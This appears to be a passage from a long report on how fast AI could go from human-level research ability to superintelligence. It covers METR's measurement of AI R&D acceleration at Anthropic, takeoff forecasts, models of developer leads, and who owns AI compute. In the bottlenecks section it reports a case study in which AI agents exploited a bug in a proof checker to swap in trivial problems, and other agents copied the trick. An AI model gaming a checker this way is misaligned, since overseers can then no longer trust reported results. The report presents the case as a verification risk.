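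That conclusion depends on the assumption that longer tasks are harder and that AI can do every task up to a certain length. Choosing between two research directions may take an expert ten minutes and still be harder to automate than a week of programming. Chan and colleagues say data are lacking on which tasks will stay difficult and how much those tasks would slow research.

The model behind the 49% figure for an explosion uses chips only to run AI workers, so a shortage of compute for experiments or training can't slow progress in it. If experiments and labour are complements, the figure is too high. The model also treats AI with better research judgement than any human only as more efficient, which could make the figure too low. It never reaches full automation, so it is little help in predicting what would happen at a company that doesn't need human researchers.

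### Frictions on the way to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks between AGI and superintelligence, with developments that might counter each one.

| Bottleneck | What might counter it |
|---|---|
| Too little good training data | Simulations and data generated by AI |
| Rising demand for money, chips and energy | Revenue from AI, greater efficiency and new infrastructure |
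| Limits of today's neural networks | New designs, perhaps found with the help of AI |
| Research problems that get harder | More capable and more efficient AI researchers |
| Dependence on human concepts | Learning from direct interaction, or large groups of AIs |
| No good tests of general superhuman ability | AI that creates tests and helps people judge results |
| Deliberate slowdown | Commercial pressure and international rivalry |

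They don't claim to know which of these would stop progress and which would only slow it, but they suspect that the growing difficulty of research is a minor problem. Keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, but if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after about 15 months. They acknowledge that this covers only the thinking part of research, since AI researchers still have to wait for experiments.

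The dependence on human concepts is more speculative. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a modern model trained only on pre-Newtonian science could work out general relativity. If superintelligence requires new concepts, and AI has to test them against the physical world, the transition can go no faster than laboratory science. But existing concepts may be enough, since by their definition superintelligence has to outperform large organisations of experts, and many fast copies of an expert-level AI might do that without new concepts.

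The lack of good tests could matter more as AI progresses. The feedback loop works only if a company can tell whether a change made its AI better, and AI systems under pressure to score well often find flaws in the test. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick, though some protested and tried to alert the organisers. People can still catch this sort of cheating when they understand the work. Once AI is well beyond them, a company may have to choose between slower progress and improvements it can't verify.

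### Adoption outside the laboratories

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society more than progress in AI capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, takes a related view and compares AI to electricity and the internet. Their opponents, who include many heads of AI companies, expect superintelligence to overcome such obstacles.

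Both could be right about different periods. A hospital may need years to change its procedures and retrain its staff before it can make full use of a new model, but the company that trained the model can use it for AI research the same day. Slow adoption therefore has little direct effect on the transition period, and superintelligence could already exist when society has barely begun to use human-level AI.

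Slow sales can indirectly delay research, because customers' spending helps pay for chips. If chips are the only limit on research effort and slow sales cut chip growth from 3.3-fold to twofold a year, progress that would have taken five years at r = 1.5 takes nearly eight. The delay is much shorter if labour can replace experiments.

Slow adoption matters more for how long control stays contested. To turn better AI into lasting control of compute, a company or government has to get factories built, contracts signed and laws passed, all of which depend on other organisations. Chan and colleagues say of technology in general that even superhuman AI would have to wait for experiments, supply chains and regulators. If these delays hold everyone up, rivals have longer to catch up. But if the leader reorganises quickly and its challengers don't, it may be able to block them before they finish,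 which would settle control sooner.

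## Measured speed-up in 2026 and forecasts of the length

Until late 2026, outsiders had to infer the pace of AI research from published models and papers. Anthropic then gave METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, access to internal data on how it develops AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. In response, several forecasters moved their dates for human-level AI earlier. The report is weaker evidence about how long the transition period will last, because progress that is fast before human-level AI may not keep accelerating afterwards.

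### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic lasted eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

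The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. To put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones, METR could use the date when most Anthropic employees got access to them. The unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

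The interval is too narrow, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well. The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the higher figure could still be right.

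METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. It is unclear how far this applies to work that is hard to specify or grade. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models already solve most of the tasks and further gains barely show. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found a similar problem in METR's own tests of public models, where the abilities that matter for AI research are rising fast and getting harder to measure.

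The measured speed-up also depends on the baseline. Anthropic progressed relatively slowly for a while before late 2025, which makes its later rise look larger. The industry as a whole was already progressing fast. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on its index sped up by 90% in April 2024, about when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI did little AI research then, so the pace can nearly double for other reasons. In a separate analysis of four capability measures, Epoch AI found no acceleration in one. In the other three, reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models, but several other curves also fitted the data well.

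### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher METR interviewed said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more ideas with AI. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

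Most of this speed-up came from AI helping people. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

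Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said such details could help other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose that redactions had occurred and which conclusions depended on them.

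METR took no payment from Anthropic but used its models for free in the work. Anthropic offered one member of the team a job during this period. The member declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. None of this suggests that METR's conclusions are wrong, but the 80% figure rests almost entirely on METR's judgement, while the 1.9 at least comes from a published analysis.

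The strongest challenge to the 80% concerns the compute that Anthropic uses for research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different quantity. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

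software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If labour and research compute both grew by the same extra factor, labour would account for 55% of the resulting speed-up. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, and Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share below half. The argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, so figures for its research compute could show it to be wrong. If it is right, the measured speed-up is less relevant to a software-driven intelligence explosion, which has to happen with a fixed stock of chips.

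### What the companies' own figures measure

Anthropic has published several figures that seem to conflict with a doubling. In September 2026 it announced that its AI, Claude, led 26% of the company's research and development work, up from almost none in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Waldvogel (2026), in *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude is taking over the work*, explains that "lead" means people only supervise and give high-level direction. Anthropic said Claude never worked fully autonomously.

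Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a much larger figure: the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. These figures measure code output and self-reported speed, while OpenAI's hundredfold rise in research compute for internal coding measures compute use.

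| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 26% of R&D work led by Claude | How often people only supervise | Whether the work gets done faster |
| 8 times as much code | Output of one kind of work | Whether the extra code is useful |
| 12 times faster | Employees' impressions of their own speed | Waiting for experiments, and ideas that fail |
| 100 times as much compute for internal coding (OpenAI) | An input to research | What the company gets from it |
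| 2 times faster progress (METR) | Growth in capability scores | Work that is hard to grade |

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR argued in the organization's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. The productivity gain is far smaller than the increase in code because people write more code when it takes less effort, and much of the extra code is worth less.

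The surveys are the weakest evidence here. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and METR's own research had found that people struggle to judge productivity gains accurately. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked how the question was worded in a survey with a fourfold result, and how long people had spent answering it.

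Anthropic's overall estimate was close to METR's. In August Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, the central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Because both estimates rely on Anthropic's data, their agreement only modestly supports either one.

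### From a doubled pace to ten times the research labour

If AI doubles the pace of overall progress, it must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers the gain in research labour from that doubling. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

The first step is from overall progress to software. Training compute did not start growing faster, so software has to supply the whole increase. If software accounted for a share f of the earlier growth, measured in doublings, its pace must rise by a factor of

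(1 + f) / f.

This comes to 2.5 if f is two thirds and 3 if f is a half. Cotra gets about 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

The second step converts the gain in software progress into a gain in labour. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments count equally and combine as in the σ = 1 case described earlier. Software progress is then proportional to the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain in software progress takes a four- to ninefold gain in labour.

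Finally, faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner. Before AI sped up research, growth in staff and compute made up for the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. At the new pace, the difficulty rises faster while the human workforce grows about as before, so AI's contribution must keep increasing to maintain the pace. Cotra estimates that the necessary gain after several months would be about tenfold, though substantially more or less is plausible.

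A tenfold gain in this sense is like giving each researcher ten days for every calendar day. That is worth more than having ten times as many staff, who would partly duplicate each other's work. A tenfold gain is also close to the employees' own figure of 12, a match Cotra finds surprising given how informal the polls were. The match is weak confirmation, because people can easily overestimate how much AI helps them.

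The second step is the most fragile. The table shows how much labour must increase under three assumptions, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

| Speed-up in software progress | Labour and experiments count equally | Labour has an exponent of 0.55 | Research compute grows by the same factor as labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 times | 3.5 times | 2 times |
| 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 5.3 times | 2.5 times |
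| 3 times | 9 times | 7.4 times | 3 times |

The estimated gain in labour depends little on the exact exponent but heavily on any increase in research compute. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic greatly expanded its experiments, the gain may be well below tenfold. But if labour were a much poorer substitute for experiments, as at σ = 0.5 in the earlier table, even unlimited labour could not have produced the speed-up on its own.

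The same reasoning explains why earlier productivity gains seemed to matter little. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times faster but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times faster. The square root of 1.6 is about 1.26, so if software accounts for 70% of progress, the overall pace rises to roughly 1.2 times what it was, or less if engineering is only part of researchers' work.

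### Whether the loop now sustains itself

A doubled pace could be the start of a self-sustaining acceleration, or a boost that fades once AI stops getting more useful. On 15 September 2026, seven weeks before METR's report, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each index point of improvement in AI raised research productivity by 9%, still below the 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration. The 9% is based on engineers' own reports of how much AI helped them.

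If each point on the index raises research productivity by 9%, productivity increases tenfold after about 27 points, while at 15% it takes about 16. If Cotra's tenfold gain is right and measures the same thing, and models gained fewer than 16 points while it happened, then the loop was above the threshold on average. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that each recent point must have raised research productivity by more than the one before. This supports the observation by Cunningham and colleagues that the loop was getting stronger, but it doesn't show that the loop had crossed the threshold.

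Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates this question from the date at which AI research becomes fully automated. Davidson made a large update towards an earlier date, since AI is both better at research and improving faster than expected. The update towards an intelligence explosion was only moderate. Davidson divides the loop into three stages:

- More capable AI provides more research labour. The evidence for this is much stronger than before, because a moderate rise in capability seems to have brought a large rise in labour.
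- More labour increases total research effort. A doubled pace counts against the view that a lack of chips stops progress almost immediately, but chips could still become the bottleneck later.
- More research effort makes AI more capable. Some of the recent speed-up came from progress being easier than expected, for example in reinforcement learning, so this stage may be slightly stronger too.

Doubting that AI caused the speed-up doesn't remove all of the evidence for a strong loop. If people made more progress with less help from AI, research effort was more productive than it seemed. But extra research compute weakens Davidson's argument at the second stage, because a speed-up that relied on more chips for experiments doesn't show what a company's AI workforce could do without them.

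### Forecasts before METR's report

Many older forecasts of takeoff are hard to compare because they measure different periods. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff, which he expected, as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This definition tests whether the world economy will already be changing fast before growth becomes extreme. It is not tied to human-level AI, so it can't directly give the length of the transition period.

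In the 2023 framework, Davidson guessed that automating all cognitive tasks would require 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20% of them. A simulation of growing investment and increasingly automated research gave a median of about three years for that transition. Nearly all of that time comes before human-level AI, so it is a forecast of how much warning people will get.

*AI 2027* presents a scenario in which a superhuman coder, an earlier version of the Automated Coder milestone, arrives in March 2027. Its median forecast from there to superintelligence was about a year, with wide margins of error. The AI Futures Project later estimated 18 months, but only to TED-AI, which is at or slightly above human level. Most of those 18 months therefore come just before the transition period, and the later estimate is slower than the first by more than the difference of roughly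 six months.

Before METR's report, several forecasters expected AI research to take longer to automate. In February 2026, Kwa used a simplified, eight-parameter version of the AI Futures Model, which predicted 99% automation of AI research and development around 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo, who has the shortest timelines in the AI Futures Project, gave SAR an even chance of arriving before 2029. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

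### The November 2026 forecasts

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts, which assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. They all now expected SAR in 2027, and they gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

They reached their dates for SAR by several routes. Most of these simply extend a recent trend and ignore any further speed-up from automation.

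| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research productivity per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

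The similar dates are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the methods use data from Anthropic. Some of the trends are also very short. Claude's share of research leadership rose from almost nothing to 26% in six months, and a straight line through those two points reaches 100% in January 2028. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, extended Anthropic's figures in a similar way. Todd projected that Claude would lead research by mid-2027 and that research would plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year. But the easiest tasks are usually automated first, and the last tenth may take as long as the rest.

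Lifland and colleagues converted METR's result, a doubled pace with about 80% of it due to AI, into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. That is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In forecasts the group had made with the AI Futures Model less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

So the model underestimated how much AI would speed up research before it could do the work alone. The group was not confident why, but one of its leading explanations is that AI close to fully automating coding may already be much more useful than the model assumed. If so, research speeds up earlier and more smoothly than in a model where the large gains come only with the Automated Coder. METR's estimate could also be too high, which would make the model's error smaller.

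The February 2027 date deserves the least weight of any date in the table. To get it, the group kept only the simulations in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. These simulations were rare and usually assumed that AI's research taste already matched that of a median researcher. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later. Also, a model that has just failed a test may be wrong in ways that choosing among its simulations can't correct.

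### What an earlier date implies about the length

The new forecasts suggest that the last steps to human-level AI could be short. If SAR arrives in mid-2027, an even chance of TED-AI before 2028 means an even chance that the step between them takes less than about six months. Some forecasters expect superintelligence soon after. Cotra's simplest extrapolation, in which the acceleration keeps compounding, reaches it within a year. Davidson's simple model, cited by Lifland and colleagues, also gives about a year, but only if a software-driven intelligence explosion happens.

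That condition matters more than the measured speed-up. If software's growth rate were now 2.5 times as high as at the start of the earlier worked example, every time in that example would be divided by 2.5. The five-year distance would take about eight months at r = 1.5, two years at r = 1 and almost three and a half years at r = 0.9. METR's report makes these shorter periods more plausible, but it doesn't show which value of r is right. r may also change as AI replaces people and as chips for experiments run short.

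An earlier arrival of human-level AI also changes who can compete for control at that point. A rival that began three years of construction on a chip factory in late 2026 would have it running well before 2032, the date in Kwa's forecast. If human-level AI arrives at the end of 2027 instead, the factory will still be two years from completion, and until then the rival will have to rely on chips that it already owns, rents or can buy.

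## Why the same lead in months grows into a larger lead in capability

A developer's lead over a rival can be measured in time, by how many months ago the leader was where the rival is now, or in capability, by how far apart their AI systems are today. A three-month lead amounts to the same capability gap throughout if progress is steady, but the gap widens if progress accelerates, because the leader gains more capability in each three months than in the three before.

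### The 18-month path

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models progress from the Automated Coder to TED-AI. Capability, F, is 0 at the first milestone and 1 at the second. A company racing at full speed takes 18 months to get from the first to the second, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. TED-AI is at or slightly above human level, so the lead in capability at the end of this path is roughly the lead at the start of the contest over control.

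With Gan's values, the speed of progress t months after the Automated Coder is

dF/dt = 0.0123 · 2^(t/12) · 10^F.

- 0.0123 is the starting speed per month. At that speed the whole path would take almost seven years.
- 2^(t/12) is the effect of more chips. Compute doubles every six months, but research speeds up only with the square root of compute, so this factor doubles every year.
- 10^F is the effect of better AI. With the same compute, research at TED-AI goes ten times as fast as at the Automated Coder.

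By month 18, more chips have multiplied the speed by 2.8 and better AI has multiplied it by 10, so progress is about 28 times as fast as at the start. Dividing the equation by 10^F and integrating from month 0 gives the company's position at any date:

10^(−F) = 1 − 0.492 · (2^(t/12) − 1).

At month 6, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.492 × 0.414, or 0.796, so the leader's F is −log10(0.796), or 0.10. A follower three months behind has the leader's month-3 values, 0.907 for the right-hand side and 0.04 for F, so the gap in F is about 0.06. At month 18, the leader's right-hand side is 0.1, so its F is 1. The follower's right-hand side is 0.322, the same as the leader's at month 15, so its F is 0.49 and the gap is 0.51.

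| Leader's month | Leader's capability | Gap to a follower three months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

The leader takes 15 months to cover the first half of the index and three months to cover the second, so a follower three months behind is only halfway when the leader reaches the end. At a constant speed, the gap would have been 0.17 throughout.

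Kokotajlo compares such developers to two identical cars that speed up on a motorway ramp, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. He makes this comparison in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, where he corrects an argument he made in 2019. DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage.

### Followers with less compute, and followers that copy

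Compute doubles every six months, so a company on the same path three months later always has 71% of the leader's compute. The gap in months would shrink if the company had a larger share and grow if it had a smaller one. The followers in the next table all start three months behind, just short of the Automated Coder and 0.03 below the leader on the index. Each follower's share of the leader's compute stays constant.

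| Follower | Gap at month 6 | Gap at month 18 | Months behind at month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same compute as the leader | 0.04 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 71% of the leader's compute | 0.06 | 0.51 | 3.0 |
| Half of the leader's compute | 0.07 | 0.65 | 4.9 |
| A quarter of the leader's compute | 0.09 | 0.80 | 8.3 |
| 71% of the leader's compute, with copying | 0.03 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

The follower with as much compute as the leader cuts its lag from three months to one, yet its gap in capability still grows about eightfold. A newspaper could correctly report either that the follower was catching up or that it was falling behind.

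Quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research. In Gan's example, a company that cuts research from 50% to 25% of its compute reaches TED-AI after 22.1 months instead of 18. A company that starts on the same day as the leader with half as many chips also takes 22.1 months, but it is still at 0.44 when the leader finishes.

The last row adds copying. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that a follower advances through its own research and by absorbing a fixed share of the gap each month, through any channel by which methods spread. Its speed is

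a + δ · G,

where a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap and δ (delta) is the share of the gap it absorbs, 10.6% a month. Nobody has measured δ. Gan chose the value so that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, which is another judgement by the AI Futures Project.

The gap shrinks whenever the leader's speed is below a + δG, the follower's speed from its own research plus copying. At the start of the path, the leader moves at 0.0123 a month. The follower moves at 0.0131, with 0.0096 from its own research and 0.0035 from copying, so the gap narrows slightly. By month 18, the leader moves at 0.35 a month, while the follower gets 0.16 from its own research and 0.03 from copying, so the gap widens by about 0.16 a month. Copying at a fixed rate helps most while progress is slow. The rate would have to be several times higher at the end to keep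 the gap from growing.

If both speeds stayed constant, the gap would settle at (leader's speed − a)/δ. A leader that advanced at 0.05 a month against a follower whose own research gave 0.03 would end up about 0.19 ahead, whatever the initial gap. Copying alone can't take a follower past the leader, because there is less to copy as the gap closes. The follower can overtake only if its own research is faster than the leader's.

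Gan's main example is a weaker rival that starts six months behind and whose own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability and date. Copying supplies 81% of its progress at first. If the leader races, the capability gap grows from 0.06 at the start to about 0.64 when the leader reaches TED-AI, even though the time lag shrinks from six months to slightly less than five. Without copying, the rival would not even have reached the Automated Coder.

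Progress that reaches everyone at the same time also shortens a lead in months. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a leader could keep a lead of 0.3 to 3 years through several years of fast progress by hoarding its ideas, but this wrongly treated a stock of ideas as a fixed amount of time. If a company has 30 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals gain ten new ideas a year, its lead is three years. If the rivals start to gain 100 a year, mostly from public research, the lead falls to less than four months. Kokotajlo concluded that a company which produces only a small fraction of all progress will find it very hard to keep a long lead in years. A company that does most of its research itself, with its own AI, is much closer to the two cars on the ramp.

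### A slower takeoff

Gan cites AI Futures Model forecasts in which this stretch has a median length of 9 to 18 months and a 10% chance of lasting more than 3.6 to 15.5 years, depending on the forecast. So a takeoff three times slower, at 54 months, is not far-fetched. How much a slower takeoff helps a follower depends on what has slowed down.

If everything runs at a third of the speed, including the growth of compute, the last three months cover as much progress as the last month of the original path. A follower three months behind trails by 0.25 when the leader finishes, half the gap on the original path. But if compute still doubles every six months and only research is less productive, the final gap is 0.40. Progress starts much more slowly but speeds up as compute grows 500-fold, so the last stretch is still steep. Making the path even longer would not bring the final gap below 0.39.

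The slower takeoff does help the follower early on. Halfway through the 54 months, the gap is only 0.02, compared with 0.08 halfway through the 18-month takeoff. Rivals and governments have several years in which a three-month lead matters little, followed by a few months in which it matters almost as much as in the fast case. Compute also probably could not keep doubling every six months for four and a half years. If its growth slowed, the final gap would be smaller.

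### Models that outsiders cannot see

All of these gaps are between each company's best systems, while outsiders mostly see the ones it has released. Chan and colleagues note that companies use the AI systems relevant to research internally first, so much of AI research could become automated without anyone outside knowing. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had to give METR access that competitors don't get, both to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about the pace of progress.

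A delay before release hides more capability as progress speeds up. On the 18-month path, if both companies release each model three months after they start using it, their released models differ by 0.04 at month 6, when the true gap is 0.06. At month 18, the released models differ by 0.20, when the true gap is 0.51.

The error is larger if the leader and follower wait different lengths of time before releasing. At month 18, the gap appears to be zero if the leader waits three months and the follower releases at once, and 0.71 if they do the reverse. The apparent lead in months is the true lead minus the leader's delay plus the follower's. Without knowing both delays, an observer can't tell a close race from one that the leader has nearly won.

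Leaders may also wait longer to release their models as those models get better at research. Whitfill describes a company that trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. If the company sells access to GPT-8, a fast follower could use it to build GPT-9 and take the lead without paying to develop the earlier models. Replies to Whitfill's post suggest that the leader would keep its best models for itself or limit how much outsiders could use them. Either choice would make the gap between publicly available models a worse guide to the real gap.

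*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how secrecy affects rivals' behaviour. Two companies choose at every moment how fast to advance, and each sees the other's progress only after a fixed lag. A company that breaks mutual restraint can build a lead before its rival notices. A longer lag allows a bigger lead, which makes restraint harder to sustain. The companies' top speed is constant in this model, so doubling the lag doubles the hidden lead. If progress were accelerating, the hidden lead would more than double.

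### What a gap on an index is worth

The size of a capability gap depends on the scale used to measure capability. Genewein and colleagues point out that exponential growth in effective compute may bring linear growth in capability, exponential growth or anything in between. If Gan's index were relabeled so that it rose by the same amount every month, the same lead in months would always produce the same gap.

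On Gan's path, with equal compute, the leader's research would go 14% faster than that of a follower three months behind at month 6, and 3.2 times as fast at month 18. To match the leader's pace with chips alone, the follower would need about 1.3 times the leader's compute at month 6 and ten times at month 18. These figures don't depend on how anyone labels the index, but they depend on Gan's assumption that better AI speeds up research tenfold along the way.

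According to Epoch AI, the best models that anyone can download have trailed the best closed models since January 2026 by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. If the frontier advanced twice as fast, four months would be 16 points. The gap in months also varies with the benchmark, and *How far behind are open models* puts it at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

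A large gap in capability may also give a company only a modest advantage in winning the market. In Gan's model of commercial competition, a company's chance of winning depends on how many months before its rivals it reaches TED-AI. A year's head start multiplies its odds against each rival by 2.5. With a three-month lead over two rivals that are level with each other, it has a 39% chance, compared with 33% in an even race, even though those rivals are only halfway along the index when it reaches TED-AI. Gan chose the sensitivity to timing so that companies in the model would put half of their compute into research, so the 39% is only an illustration.

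A follower can also come to need less time to close the same capability gap. Suppose Gan's weaker follower and the leader both pause when they are six months apart, and the follower then secretly resumes. If it resumed at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it resumed two years later, it would need only 5.7 months, because its stock of chips would have kept growing while the gap on the index stayed the same.

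How much a lead in capability is worth also varies by field. Chan and colleagues think a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and they give cyberspace as an example. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that who gains power depends on what drives the progress. If better software alone drives it, most of the power goes to the owners of AI chips and algorithms, probably in the United States. If progress also needs better chip designs, power spreads to firms and countries in the semiconductor supply chain, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If it needs many more chip factories, countries with a strong industrial base, such as China, have a better chance of gaining power, even if their AI is well behind when construction starts.

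## Who controls compute and how fast that can change

The longer the contest lasts, the more a rival can do to counter the leader's advantage in chips. In six months it can use only chips that already exist or are close to delivery, but in ten years it could build a chip industry. Control also depends on more than ownership, since some leading developers rent nearly all of their chips and could lose access to them even if the machines stay where they are.

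### Owners and users

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* ranks Google first, with about a quarter of all compute sold since 2022. About three quarters of Google's share comes from its own chips, called TPUs, while the other four companies rely mostly on Nvidia's.

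OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025, regardless of who owned it. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

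| Developer | Compute used (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Owner of most of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Its parent, SpaceX |

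These add up to about 6.1 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's stock at 17.1 million, so the five developers used a little over a third of it. Much of the rest runs advertising and recommendation systems or serves other cloud customers.

The stock of compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but growth is probably slowing. Epoch AI finds that the compute added each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Even so, the December 2025 figures are well out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than OpenAI's entire fleet nine months earlier.

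Compute is also concentrated by country. Since 2022, 72% of it has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, so almost everyone's future supply depends on it.

### Building against the clock

If the world's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, the chips that exist at the start make up 1/2.5^t of the stock after t years. They are still 63% of it after six months, and 25% after 18 months. After ten years they would be about 0.01%, though growth almost certainly can't continue at that rate for so long.

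Installing new chips in a finished data centre takes weeks or months. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A company that already has a building can go much faster. In 2024 xAI, now SpaceXAI, set up its Colossus 1 data centre in a disused factory in about four months, using gas turbines for power that the local grid could not yet supply. In crowded regions a large grid connection can take years.

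The chips take several months to make, and new customers have to wait behind those who have already reserved factory capacity. New designs take longer to become available in large numbers. Nesov guesses in a forum post (*Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*) that most installations of an Nvidia system announced for 2027 will not be complete until 2029. Building new chip plants takes the longest. TSMC started building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024.

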